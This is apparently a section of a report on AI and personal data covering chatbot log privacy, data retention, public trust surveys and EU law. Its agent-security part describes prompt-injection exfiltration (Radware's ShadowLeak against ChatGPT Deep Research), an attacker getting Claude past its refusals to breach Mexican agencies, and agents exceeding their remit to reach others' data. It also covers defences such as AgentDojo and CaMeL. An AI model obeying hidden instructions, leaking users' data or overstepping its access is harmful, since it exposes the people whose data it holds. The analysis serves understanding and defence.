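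In February 2026, two American courts ruled differently on whether people can keep their work with a chatbot from the other side in a case. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff held that prosecutors could use documents a fraud defendant had created with Claude while preparing his defence. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, the defendant's lawyers had not told him to use it, and Anthropic's privacy policy gave him little reason to expect confidentiality. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a plaintiff without a lawyer hand over her work with ChatGPT. The judge relied on a separate rule, which protects material people prepare for a lawsuit unless they reveal it to their opponent or make it likely that the opponent will get it. If Marta asked a chatbot about her rights and later sued her employer, she could not be sure whether the court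 would make her hand over the conversation.

### What protects a stored chat

No single protection works against everyone who might read a chat.

| Protection | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Thieves, staff and legal demands that arrive after deletion | Anyone who gets access sooner, or a court order to stop deleting |
| Temporary chats | Training, and people who later look through the account's history | Safety reviewers and legal demands while a copy exists |
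| Zero data retention | Later reading of prompts and answers at the model's provider | Access to copies that the customer or a wrapper keeps |
| Processing on the device | Access by the provider's staff, and leaks from its servers | Anyone who gets into the phone or its backups |
| Sealed computing | Reading by the server's operator while the model is working | Flaws in the sealed software or chip, and copies saved elsewhere |

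*Processing on the device* means running the model on the user's own phone or computer, so the question never reaches a company's server. If Codeway's app had worked this way and kept its chats on the phone, there would have been no central database to leak. But a phone can run only a fairly small model, which gives worse answers to difficult questions. Some apps also send harder questions to a server, which exposes them to the usual risks.

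*Sealed computing*, usually called confidential computing, lets a larger model answer on a server without the operator seeing the question. The chip decrypts the message only inside a protected area of memory. Before sending anything, the user's device can request *remote attestation*, a statement signed by the chip that identifies exactly which software is running there. This helps only if someone has checked that the software does not save or forward the chats. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such guarantees are stronger than a written policy but lists software updates and appeals among the unsolved problems. Someone has to check the software again after each update.

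*Zero data retention* is a contract under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. It conflicts with safety monitoring because some misuse becomes visible only across many conversations, so in June 2026 Anthropic began keeping business customers' chats with its most capable models for 30 days. Banks, hospitals and law firms objected that they could not use the models with confidential material, and Microsoft restricted its staff's use of them. Anthropic dropped the requirement in September, as Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

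Both companies have since turned to automated monitoring of data that the customer controls. Anthropic's version stores the data in the customer's own cloud account. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that looks for patterns of misuse and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of the problem. For customers who store chats on its servers instead, OpenAI is developing encryption with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material.

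Willing advises buyers to ask what else a provider keeps under zero retention, such as technical records and safety signals. A record that a clinic employee used the model for two hours on Tuesday night might be harmless, but a safety alert about self-harm on the same account could reveal a lot.

These contracts are for eligible business customers, and Marta has a personal account. She could ask her question in a temporary chat and leave out her employer's name, but Google would still hold the question for three days and OpenAI for up to a month.

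## Data theft through AI agents and with AI tools

A chatbot's logs contain only what Marta types or uploads. If she connects an AI agent to her email, calendar and files, the agent can also read years of letters from her clinic. A thief can trick her agent into handing over the letters, or use his own agent to break into the clinic's database.

### How an agent gives data away

A language model receives its user's request, its maker's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text. Developers can label the parts, but the model may still treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. *Prompt injection* exploits this weakness by hiding instructions in material an agent will read.

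The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which a website's database runs text that a visitor typed into a form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from the other text they process.

A model can reveal private information even when its output is restricted. In *Hidden Risks of Jev*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that gives only a yes or no, a choice from a list, or a score. Applications use these answers to make decisions, such as whether to approve a bank transfer. The simulated attacker could change only the user's message, not the question or the application's hidden records. In some messages, the attacker claimed that the records were out of date and supplied a false story. The researchers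 found that manipulated messages could steer the model's decisions, and that its short answers could reveal private facts from the records.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) explained that such tricks can lead to theft when an agent has access to private data, reads text from untrusted sources and can send information out. If any one of these is missing, an attacker may still be able to mislead the agent but cannot use it to steal data. If Marta's agent can read her inbox but cannot send messages or open web pages, a hidden instruction might spoil its summary of her mail but could not make it send the clinic's letters to an attacker.

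Marta's inbox contains private data, and it also contains untrusted text, because anyone can send her an email. An agent can leak her data by email, but it can also do so by opening a web address with her diagnosis written into it, which reveals to the website's owner that she has diabetes.

### The ShadowLeak attack

*ShadowLeak* (2025), by the security company Radware, demonstrates such an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and a user's connected accounts to write a report. The attacker sent an ordinary-looking email containing instructions that a human reader would not see. The victim did not have to open it. When the victim later asked for a report on their recent emails, the agent read the planted message too. It then took a name and address from another email, added them to a URL and opened it. The request went out from OpenAI's servers, so security software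 on the victim's network could not detect it.

OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published it by stopping ChatGPT from adding information to web addresses, so the agent could no longer send data out that way. Radware then got around the fix by using addresses prepared in advance. In December 2025, OpenAI responded by stopping the agent from opening links in emails unless the link was already publicly known or the user had supplied it. Both fixes make it harder for an agent that obeys a hidden instruction to send anything to the attacker, but neither guarantees that the agent will ignore the instruction.

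### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can also reveal too much while doing what its user asked, as when Marta's assistant hinted at her diabetes in a hotel booking. The risk grows when an assistant has a memory, because facts from one conversation can appear in another.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models share remembered facts only where appropriate. The model has more than 100 personal details in memory about each invented user and writes messages on the user's behalf. Each detail is necessary in some messages and inappropriate in others. For example, a user's diabetes belongs in a message to a doctor but not in one to a landlord.

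The worst model revealed up to 69% of the details it should have withheld. OpenAI's GPT-5 leaked only 0.1% on a single task, but the total rose to 9.6% over 40 tasks and to 25.1% when it ran each task five times. It leaked different details on different runs, so one test without leaks is weak evidence that an assistant will protect private information. Telling models to be careful with private information did not fix this, because they tended to share either everything or nothing. Newer models may leak less, but people also use an assistant for far more than 40 tasks.

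Employees sometimes give AI tools sensitive data themselves. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) found that about one in 28 prompts in the companies it monitored carried a high risk of exposing such data. Employees wrote an average of 78 prompts each in those two months, including nearly three risky ones. Check Point sells security products, so it has an interest in finding such risks.

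According to Privacy International's *When AI agents act outside their remit*, agents under test at several AI developers got into outside organisations' systems in 2026 and reached data that nobody had given them access to.

### The thefts from Mexican government agencies

Thieves also use AI to break into databases directly. The best-documented case began in December 2025, when someone used Anthropic's Claude to attack Mexican government agencies. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the attacker's conversations with Claude in publicly accessible material.

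Gambit says the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including voter records, civil registry files and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records (Claims Journal, 2026). Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the last figure cannot be a count of individuals. The attacker exploited at least 20 security flaws.

Check Point reports that investigators recovered 1,088 prompts from the attacker's servers, and that Claude ran 5,317 commands in response, nearly five per prompt. Claude at first refused some requests and objected that an honest security tester would have no reason to delete logs, but the attacker eventually got past its safeguards.

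The attacker also used OpenAI's models. According to Check Point, GPT-4.1 analysed data from the compromised servers, and the attacker used its output to give Claude new tasks. OpenAI says its tools refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules. Both statements could be true if the model did not detect that the analysis was part of a crime.

Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts involved, which leaves little doubt that the attacker used Claude. The extent of the theft is less certain. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, the state of Jalisco denied that its systems had been broken into, and SC Media reports that the tax authority also dismissed the claim. Gambit had a reason to want attention, because it published its research on the day it announced $61 million in funding, but an agency that has lost citizens' data also has a reason to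 deny it.

AI can also make stolen data more useful to criminals. Check Point describes EvilTokens, a criminal service that breaks into business email accounts. A language model reads up to 5,000 of a victim's emails and picks out account numbers, payment deadlines and who reports to whom. A second model then drafts a fraudulent request for money in the victim's writing style. Reading that many emails used to take a thief days, so many stolen inboxes probably went largely unread.

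### The rise in reported breaches

Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, has published unusually detailed counts of companies' reports of personal data exposed through unauthorised access. The table uses the monthly figures from its summary of recent trends, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*.

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
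| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate rose about fivefold between September and October. There were 2,094 reports in six and a half months, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous financial year, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026).

These figures count reports, not attacks. When a company's contractor loses data, the company and the contractor may both report the incident. If the contractor serves many companies, one break-in can produce hundreds of reports. On 13 November, an attack on KARTE, a service run by the Japanese company Plaid, exposed data from about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (Jiji Press, 2026). If each company reported it, this attack alone would produce more reports than the regulator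 received between April and mid-October.

Attacks on such suppliers have become more common. Jiji Press cites a survey by MM Research Institute, which counted fewer than ten breaches a month at business cloud providers until the summer and 52 in November. The October jump in the regulator's figures probably reflects both more attacks and more reports per attack.

The regulator's total of 260 million people affected since April is more than twice Japan's population because it counts a person again each time a breach exposes their data. The figures are preliminary and leave out breaches at government bodies and those that banks and telecoms companies report through other ministries.

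Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has reported a similar change without giving numbers. In late September, attacks had not yet risen comparably despite a record number of software repairs (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By 3 November, experts had still not seen attackers exploit flaws more often, even though software makers were finding many more of them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

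These statements do not necessarily conflict. Incidents can take weeks to come to light, and criminals who switch to AI tools raise the number of AI-assisted attacks even if the total stays the same.

### How firmly the evidence points to AI

The Japanese regulator does not mention AI in its figures. *Double Trouble* says that many of the breaches "are thought" to involve AI, but does not give a percentage. Cheap attack software built around AI agents spread in the same months, which is consistent with that claim, but timing alone cannot show how many of the 830 reports would have come in without AI.

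The evidence for individual attacks ranges from strong to weak. In South Korea, thieves exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions, including their incomes and borrowing histories. Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that the suspected tool is Artex AI, which is Chinese. The country's president, Lee Jae Myung, was more cautious, saying only that there were signs that agents had played a part in some of the break-ins.

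Spain's privacy regulator has announced the first data breach reported to it that was blamed on an AI agent. The agent altered personal records and accessed invoices. Markovic (2026), in *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*, notes that this account comes from the affected organisation and still needs analysis. The regulator said one notification could not establish a trend.

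*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public catalogue, lists 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026. It rates AI use as confirmed in 146, strongly supported in 110 and suspected in 33. Only 57 have reports from two or more independent publishers. AI assisted a human in 197 cases and ran the attack on its own in 25. Incidents rose from 80 in 2025 to 177 in 2026. However, the catalogue includes frauds with faked voices and video, and it counts published incidents, whose number depends partly on publishers' interest in AI.

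The true number could be much higher. Check Point says all the AI-run operations it described were discovered because the attackers made mistakes or an AI company was monitoring its own service. The victims' security systems did not identify the AI, because its commands look like those of a skilled person. A careful thief who runs an open-weight model on his own computer avoids the AI company's monitoring.

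It is therefore well established that AI has been used in particular thefts, and it probably caused part of the recent rise, but nobody has measured how much. AI seems to help mainly by making thefts cheaper to carry out. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the NCSC's view that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploit are new. However, an agent can now try every possible way in quickly, learn from each failure and continue without a break.

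Two cases show how little human effort an attack can now take. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that an agent with only rudimentary instructions found and exploited an SQL injection flaw at a healthcare organisation in Argentina in 90 minutes. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* that a single operator used agents to automate more than 100 attacks, compromise 27 organisations and steal over 600,000 credit card records. Attackers may now use agents to target small clinics that were once not worth a skilled hacker's time.

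### Protecting agents from hidden instructions

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a standard test of defences against prompt injection. It gives agents 97 tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat, and hides attacks in what they read. The strongest attack made an undefended GPT-4o carry out the attacker's goal more than half the time.

One defence is to narrow the agent's permissions. When the agent had to choose the tools it needed before reading any untrusted text, and lost access to the rest, the attack succeeded less than 8% of the time. This had little downside in the test, but it cannot help when the task and the theft require the same tool, as when an agent needs to be able to send email to answer Marta's messages.

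Another defence is a filter that looks for malicious instructions. Filters often do well against known attacks, but an attacker can adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, including filters. Most had let through almost no attacks in their original evaluations, but attacks designed for each defence got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. Even a filter that stops 99% of attempts gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each email has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 100 has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

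A more dependable approach separates trusted from untrusted text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind researchers built to do this. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the emails and web pages, but it has no tools and cannot change the plan. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before sending any data out.

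If Marta asks CaMeL to send her clinic's new opening hours to her sister, a hidden instruction in an email cannot add a step that forwards her test results to a stranger, but it could still make the second model report the wrong hours. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with guaranteed protection against the attacks it covers, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL also processed nearly three times as much text, and it requires someone to write the rules.

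Companies can also make the agent ask for permission before it sends anything. This works only if the person reads the request, and people who see many harmless requests may stop reading them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not prove that users were careless, but it shows that asking rarely changed what the agent did.

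Check Point found a flaw in Claude Code, since repaired, that let attackers use a malicious settings file in a shared project to steal a developer's access key before the program asked whether to trust the project. The key could give an attacker access to the whole team's workspace.

### Protecting databases from AI-assisted thieves

The NCSC says that ordinary good practice, such as repairing known flaws promptly and limiting who can reach each system, would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The agents also try so many things in quick succession that anyone watching can easily detect them. The agency warns that future tools may be harder to detect.

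This advice is hard to follow. Many organisations have years of old systems to repair, and Johnson notes that the rush to fix flaws found by AI appears to have helped cause recent outages in the United States. Delay has also become more dangerous, because a forgotten password or access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes.

Keeping less data limits the damage when other defences fail. Spain's regulator recommends this alongside tighter access and closer control of suppliers. If the online chemist deletes orders after one year instead of seven, and its sales are steady, a thief who copies the database gets about a seventh as many orders. The chemist loses some sales history. Tax law may require it to keep invoices for longer, but an invoice does not have to say that Marta bought glucose test strips. Suppliers must delete their copies too, or an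 attack on a company like Plaid can expose orders the chemist thought it had erased.

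## How privacy harms affect public trust in AI

Most people never learn whether a thief copied their records or a company trained a model on their chats. Their trust in AI probably depends less on what has happened to their own data than on what they hear, what they assume and what they think of the organisations involved.

### How many people distrust AI with their data

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed a representative panel of 5,119 US adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). 71% expected the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3% more secure. The rest expected little difference or weren't sure. About six in ten lacked confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

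People in other countries are wary too. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG, found that 54% were wary of trusting AI systems. Trust was lower in advanced economies (39%) than in emerging ones (57%). Some of that gap may come from who answered. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the study's Nigerian respondents, for example, were more urban and better educated than the country's population. But the differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education.

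The AI Index also reports polling by Ipsos, which covered 30 countries in 2025. That year, 48% of adults trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, compared with 50% in 2023 and 47% in 2024. The list of countries changed over those years, so such small changes mean little.

Other measures have changed more, but in different directions. In 17 countries that the Melbourne team had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people who considered AI systems trustworthy fell from 63% to 56% by 2024, and the share worried about AI rose from 49% to 62%. But Content Engine's *Trust in AI Surges as Consumers Take a More Transactional View* reports that trust in AI rose by 16 points in 2025 in an advertising-industry survey of 1,245 Americans. Both results can be right, because they cover different years and countries. People can also come to trust AI's answers more without trusting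 it more with their data.

### How wording and recruitment change the result

Two companies that sell privacy products have published more alarming figures. The 90% in Malwarebytes' *90% of people don’t trust AI with their data* (2026) is the share of respondents who were worried about AI using their data without consent, which is slightly different from distrust. Someone who trusts an AI company to keep chats safe could still have said they were worried, because hardly anyone wants a company to use their data without asking.

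The respondents were readers of the Malwarebytes newsletter, and the company admits that they probably care more about privacy than most people. This can skew the result a great deal. If half of all adults were worried about AI and their data, and worried people were nine times as likely as others to read a security newsletter, 90% of the newsletter's readers would be worried.

Cloaked's *How Americans Feel About Sharing Their Data With AI* reports that 18% of 1,009 US adults trusted AI to keep their personal data secure. The other 82% may include people who were unsure. Cloaked does not explain how it found its respondents, and the survey may overstate trust because 52% of them were millennials and only 7% were baby boomers. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026*, 48% of Americans aged 65 and over did not trust AI at all, about twice the share among millennials.

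| Survey | Who answered | What they answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults in a representative panel | 71% expect AI to make their information less secure |
| Ipsos, in Stanford HAI | 23,216 adults in 30 countries | 48% trust companies that use AI to protect their data |
| Malwarebytes | 1,235 readers of its newsletter | 90% worry about AI using their data without consent |
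| Cloaked | 1,009 US adults, recruitment not explained | 18% trust AI to keep their data secure |

Campaign groups also have a stake in the results of polls they commission. A poll of 1,251 likely voters for Demand Progress (2026), an American group that opposes warrantless surveillance, found that 66% thought the government should not be able to force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for analysing citizens' data. If the pollsters used the words "force" and "unrestricted", they encouraged that answer. A question about searches with a warrant would probably have produced a different result.

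The Pew and Ipsos figures are the better guide, and they suggest that between half and three quarters of adults doubt that their data is safe with AI.

### Privacy among the other reasons for distrust

People may distrust AI for reasons other than how it handles their data. In May 2026 the British consumer group Which? surveyed 2,074 UK adults. Its report, *Consumer concerns about how businesses handle their data and use AI*, found that 69% were worried about how businesses use AI. Asked to explain why in their own words, around a third expressed a broad distrust that they often could not define, such as "I don't trust AI". Others feared mistakes, fraud, fake content or never being able to reach a human.

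A few people mentioned the misuse of customer data, but privacy was not one of the main themes. The survey had a separate question about data, so some people may not have repeated that worry when asked about AI. On that question, 72% were worried about the security of data they share, and just over half of those mentioned hacking, theft or scams.

Privacy is a common reason for not using chatbots. A February 2026 Pew survey asked the 51% of American adults who never use them about five possible reasons. *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% of these non-users, or about 28% of all adults, called concern about their personal information a major reason. More non-users (60%) cited lack of interest, while 45% cited doubts about chatbots' accuracy and 29% cited not knowing how to use them.

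These reasons overlap, so probably fewer than 28% of Americans would start using chatbots if their data were safe. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60% of non-users, so at most 40% could have cited privacy without also citing lack of interest. Better data protection might therefore win over up to a fifth of American adults, and probably far fewer, because many of them also distrust chatbots' answers.

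Gillespie and colleagues asked people about a longer list of possible harms. The table shows how many were at least moderately concerned about each harm and how many had experienced or observed it.

| Possible harm from AI | Concerned | Experienced or observed |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and other cybersecurity risks | 85% | 44% |
| Loss of human interaction | 83% | 55% |
| Misinformation | 82% | 52% |
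| Loss of privacy or intellectual property | 82% | 41% |
| Job loss | 80% | 42% |
| Inaccurate results | 77% | 54% |
| Bias or unfair treatment | 68% | 31% |

The levels of concern are so similar that they may partly reflect a general unease about AI. The figures in the last column differ more. More people had experienced an inaccurate result than a loss of privacy, even though the privacy question also covered intellectual property. Surveys of experience understate how often private information is exposed, relative to how often AI makes errors, because a user can see a wrong answer on the screen but nobody tells Marta when a contractor reads her chat.

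### Whether exposure lowers trust

Much of this distrust is older than chatbots, so AI cannot have caused all of it. In a survey by the Pew Research Center (2019), 70% of Americans already said that their personal data was less secure than five years earlier. That is close to the 71% who expected AI to make it less secure in 2026, although the earlier question asked about past changes rather than future ones. Even the Malwarebytes readers were slightly more likely to worry about corporations misusing their data (92%) than about AI using it without consent. Many people seem to have extended an existing distrust of companies to AI.

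Survey data from New Zealand offer some evidence that particular leaks raise public concern. After large breaches in the health sector, 56% of New Zealanders were concerned about the security of health information in 2026, up 10 points in a year, according to the country's Privacy Commissioner. This was the biggest rise for any issue in the annual survey. Concern about the three leading issues, including the use of AI to make decisions about people, rose by only 2 to 5 points. If people had become more anxious about everything, the increases should have been more similar.

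Two surveys a year apart still can't prove that the breaches caused the change, and the question was about health information in general, not AI. The British answers also suggest a link between breaches and worry. Some people told Which? that they worried because thieves had already misused their data, and others because they had read about attacks on large companies such as Marks & Spencer. However, people don't always know why they feel as they do.

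In a stronger test, researchers would show a randomly chosen half of the participants a news report about a leak and the other half a report on something else. Any later difference between the halves would then come from the report about the leak. Ideally, the researchers would also look at what participants typed into a chatbot afterwards, because someone can express alarm in a questionnaire and then keep using chatbots as before.

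Gillespie and colleagues studied the causes of trust in AI using structural equation modelling, which estimates several linked relationships at once. They estimated how strongly each factor was associated with trust, holding the other factors constant, and how strongly trust was associated with acceptance of AI. The association between trust and acceptance had a strength of 0.43. Multiplying a factor's association with trust by 0.43 gives its indirect association with acceptance, and adding its direct association gives the total.

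| Factor | Link to trust | Direct link to acceptance | Total link to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in laws and institutions | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Expected benefits | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Knowledge of AI and training in it | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Perceived risks | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

Perceived risks appear to have very little effect on trust, but leaks could still reduce it. The model combines privacy with every other risk, including job loss and pollution, so it cannot isolate the effect of privacy. A leak might also reduce trust by damaging people's confidence in companies and regulators, which the model counts under institutions.

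The large figure for institutions is also weaker evidence than it looks. One of the statements behind it was that there are enough safeguards to make the respondent feel comfortable with the use of AI. Agreeing with that is close to saying you trust AI, so the model partly compares trust with itself. Trust could also be the cause rather than the effect, since someone who already likes AI may assume the law is adequate, and 83% of respondents did not know of any law or policy in their country that applied to AI.

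I think exposing private information lowers trust, mainly by confirming what people already suspect about the organisations that hold their data. The New Zealand result is the best support for this, but it is only one result. This explanation would also account for why people can distrust AI in general without being able to name anything an AI system has done to them.

### What distrustful people do differently

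Some people stop using a service altogether. In the Malwarebytes survey, 43% said they had stopped using ChatGPT. That figure is unlikely to be typical, because the share of American adults who use ChatGPT rose from 34% in 2025 to 44% in 2026, according to Pew. In New Zealand, 66% of people said they would consider changing service providers over poor privacy or security, though they may not actually do so.

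Refusing a public service can do more harm than refusing a chatbot. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, polled 1,008 adults in 2026, and 74% were worried about the privacy and security of the personal data the government holds. StateScoop's *Majority of Americans want stronger oversight of government data-sharing* reports that 44% of respondents agreed they would not sign up for government benefits they were eligible for if they were unsure how the government would use their data.

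This question was hypothetical and did not mention AI. People who need help with food or medical bills may well apply despite their doubts. Route Fifty's *Data privacy emerges as a ‘core American value,’ expert says* (2026) offers a little evidence of real behaviour. It quotes a state official who had seen fewer people from "certain populations" using public benefits and a large drop in calls to a bilingual phone line, but who gave no numbers. Some callers may have stayed away because they feared deportation, others because they had already left the state or no longer qualified.

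People who keep using a service may hold back information. Among the Malwarebytes readers, 84% had not shared personal health information with an AI tool. Some of them presumably never used one, so the figure does not measure how many decided against asking a health question. In Pew's representative survey, 20% of adults got medical advice from chatbots, or about two in five chatbot users. Distrust evidently does not keep most health questions away from AI, although people may leave out details when they ask.

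People also protect themselves by giving false information. Nearly one in three people in the Cloaked survey had given an AI platform a fake name or birthday. Among Malwarebytes readers, the share who use fake data whenever they can rose from 33% to 38% in a year. A false birthday makes it harder for data brokers to join records, but does much less against a language model that can infer a person's age. A made-up surname won't worsen the advice Marta gets from a chatbot, but a false blood sugar reading could lead to advice that hurts her.

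*Self-censorship* means avoiding a subject for fear of being watched. It is the hardest response to measure, because nobody can count the questions people decide not to ask. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's poll, 73% of respondents thought it likely that the government could use their data to track anyone it wanted. Schneier expects people who believe this to conform, but the poll result alone does not show that they do.

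To measure self-censorship, a researcher needs records of what people searched for before and after they learned about surveillance. The researcher also needs a comparison, since people's interests change for other reasons. For example, a fall in searches about protests would be much better evidence if searches about football stayed level. The difference between the two changes would estimate the effect, at least for people who kept searching.

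### Why distrustful people keep using AI

Pew surveys found that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although the question changed slightly. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots and also the most pessimistic about AI. Two thirds of them use chatbots, and 48% expect AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

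One explanation is that people dislike the risk to their data but think the help is worth it. There is good evidence that users find chatbots helpful. In the Pew survey, 30% of adults said that chatbots made them more productive, and 5% said chatbots made them less productive. Since only 49% used chatbots, about three in five users saw a benefit. The advertising-industry survey found that nearly 60% of consumers would share data for personalised shopping recommendations, but its sponsors have an interest in that result, just as Cloaked has an interest in showing that people are afraid.

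Ipsos' *People don’t trust AI tools, but use them anyway* reports that two in three users do not trust AI tools, yet 73% like using them for personal tasks. Only 29% said they trusted a tool enough not to check its work. Using a distrusted tool is less puzzling when the distrust concerns accuracy, because users can catch the tool's mistakes. They have no similar way to check what happens to a chat after they send it.

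The other explanation is resignation, as Draper and Turow argue. In a Pew survey reported by 9to5Mac (2023), 73% of Americans felt they had little or no control over the data that companies collect about them, and 79% felt this way about the government. An earlier Pew report found that Americans were also unconvinced that such data collection benefited them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had accepted a good bargain.

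Surveys that ask whether people worry about their data can miss resignation, because a resigned person can give the same answer as someone who trusts the company completely. Some people told Which? that they were not worried about their data because worrying was pointless when they could do nothing about it.

However, resignation does not explain chatbot use very well, because people can refuse. About half of American adults never use a chatbot. Resignation is a better explanation where people can't easily refuse, as with a police camera in the street or a benefits database. Work falls in between. Half of the employees in the Melbourne study felt they would be left behind if they did not use AI, and some have employers who expect it.

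If people put up with data collection only because they feel helpless, they should protect themselves more when they feel less helpless. The Malwarebytes results fit this prediction. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of readers who felt resigned to losing their data fell from 74% to 63%, while the share who opted out of data collection where possible rose from 75% to 82%. But different readers may have answered each year, and the survey did not show that the people who felt less resigned were the ones who began opting out.

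Convenience better explains why people open a chatbot, while resignation better explains why they put up with its terms. Marta may value the answers and dislike trusting the company with her diagnosis, but no company lets her write the terms. More than half of the people in the Cloaked survey had accepted that companies knew more about them than they liked, and nearly all of them kept using the same apps.

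A direct test would offer users a more private version of the same chatbot and measure what they would give up for it. Cloaked found that 44% of respondents said they would pay more for a service that guaranteed never to process their data with AI. This is weak evidence, since respondents didn't have to pay anything and Cloaked sells privacy products. If people did switch to a private version that was slightly slower or more expensive, convenience could not be the whole explanation.

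### When distrust is justified and what it costs

Distrust is justified when it matches what an organisation does. People who suspect that chatbot companies train on their conversations by default, or that strangers may read them, are right about most of the large companies. Their distrust is useful if it leads them to change a setting, leave out a name or choose a different service. It can also put pressure on companies. Malwarebytes credits public concern with persuading Mozilla to add a button that turns off the AI features in its Firefox web browser.

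But people's distrust of AI often seems to depend little on who runs it. In the Cloaked survey, Meta AI's users were the most likely to trust AI with their data, at 36%, compared with 20% of ChatGPT's users. Yet Meta, unlike OpenAI, gives Americans no simple switch to opt out of AI training. People who care less about privacy may be more willing to choose Meta AI, and Cloaked does not say how many Meta AI users it surveyed. Still, the result gives companies little reason to think that better privacy protection will earn them more trust.

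Distrusting every AI system equally can also keep people from help that carries little risk, and it gives them no reason to look for safer systems. If Marta never asks whether she has to tell her employer about her diabetes, she may reveal it unnecessarily or miss out on support at work. She could ask in general terms or call a patients' charity.

Distrust is hardest to address when it is justified but also harms the people who feel it. An immigrant may decide not to enrol in Medicaid after hearing that health officials wrongly sent patients' data to ICE. That person has understood the risk correctly but still has to manage without the insurance. Reassurance would be the wrong remedy, because it would mean asking people to trust a system that has already exposed the data of patients like them.

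## European law on personal data and AI

People in the European Union (EU) who distrust a company with their data can refuse its service or turn to the law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to most organisations that handle personal data in the EU, and to foreign companies that sell to people there or monitor their behaviour. The AI Act, a newer law, bans some uses of AI and will impose duties on others.

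### What the GDPR requires of an AI system

Suppose a health insurer wants to train a model on its EU customers' records to predict who will make large claims. Under the GDPR, it needs at least one of six *legal grounds*: the person's consent, a contract with them, a legal obligation, somebody's vital interests, a public task or a legitimate interest.

*Legitimate interest* lets a company use personal data without consent if it needs the data for a lawful aim and the person's interests and rights don't outweigh that aim. Companies that train language models on scraped web pages usually rely on this ground, since they cannot ask everyone for consent. Health data has extra protection, so an insurer using it would also need a specific exception, such as explicit consent.

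The insurer must state why it collects data and may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose. It collected Marta's clinic bills to pay them, so it would have to justify training a model on them. It may also use only the data it needs. This rule is awkward for developers of language models, because the models tend to improve with more text. In practice, the argument is about which data, such as scanned passports, a developer could leave out without making the model much worse.

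European data protection law gives people the right to see their data, to correct it and, in certain cases, to have it erased. A company normally has a month to respond to a request. People can also refuse a decision that a machine makes alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for some contracts, for decisions that a law authorises and for cases where the person has given explicit consent.

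In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a person's credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score. The German credit agency SCHUFA had argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The ruling closed a gap in the rule on automated decisions. In February 2025 the court added that people can demand an explanation they can understand of how a company used their data to reach such a decision.

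### A request for erasure

If Marta asks the online chemist to erase her data, it can find her by her email address and delete her orders, apart from any invoices it must keep under tax law. It must also pass her request on to the companies that received the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

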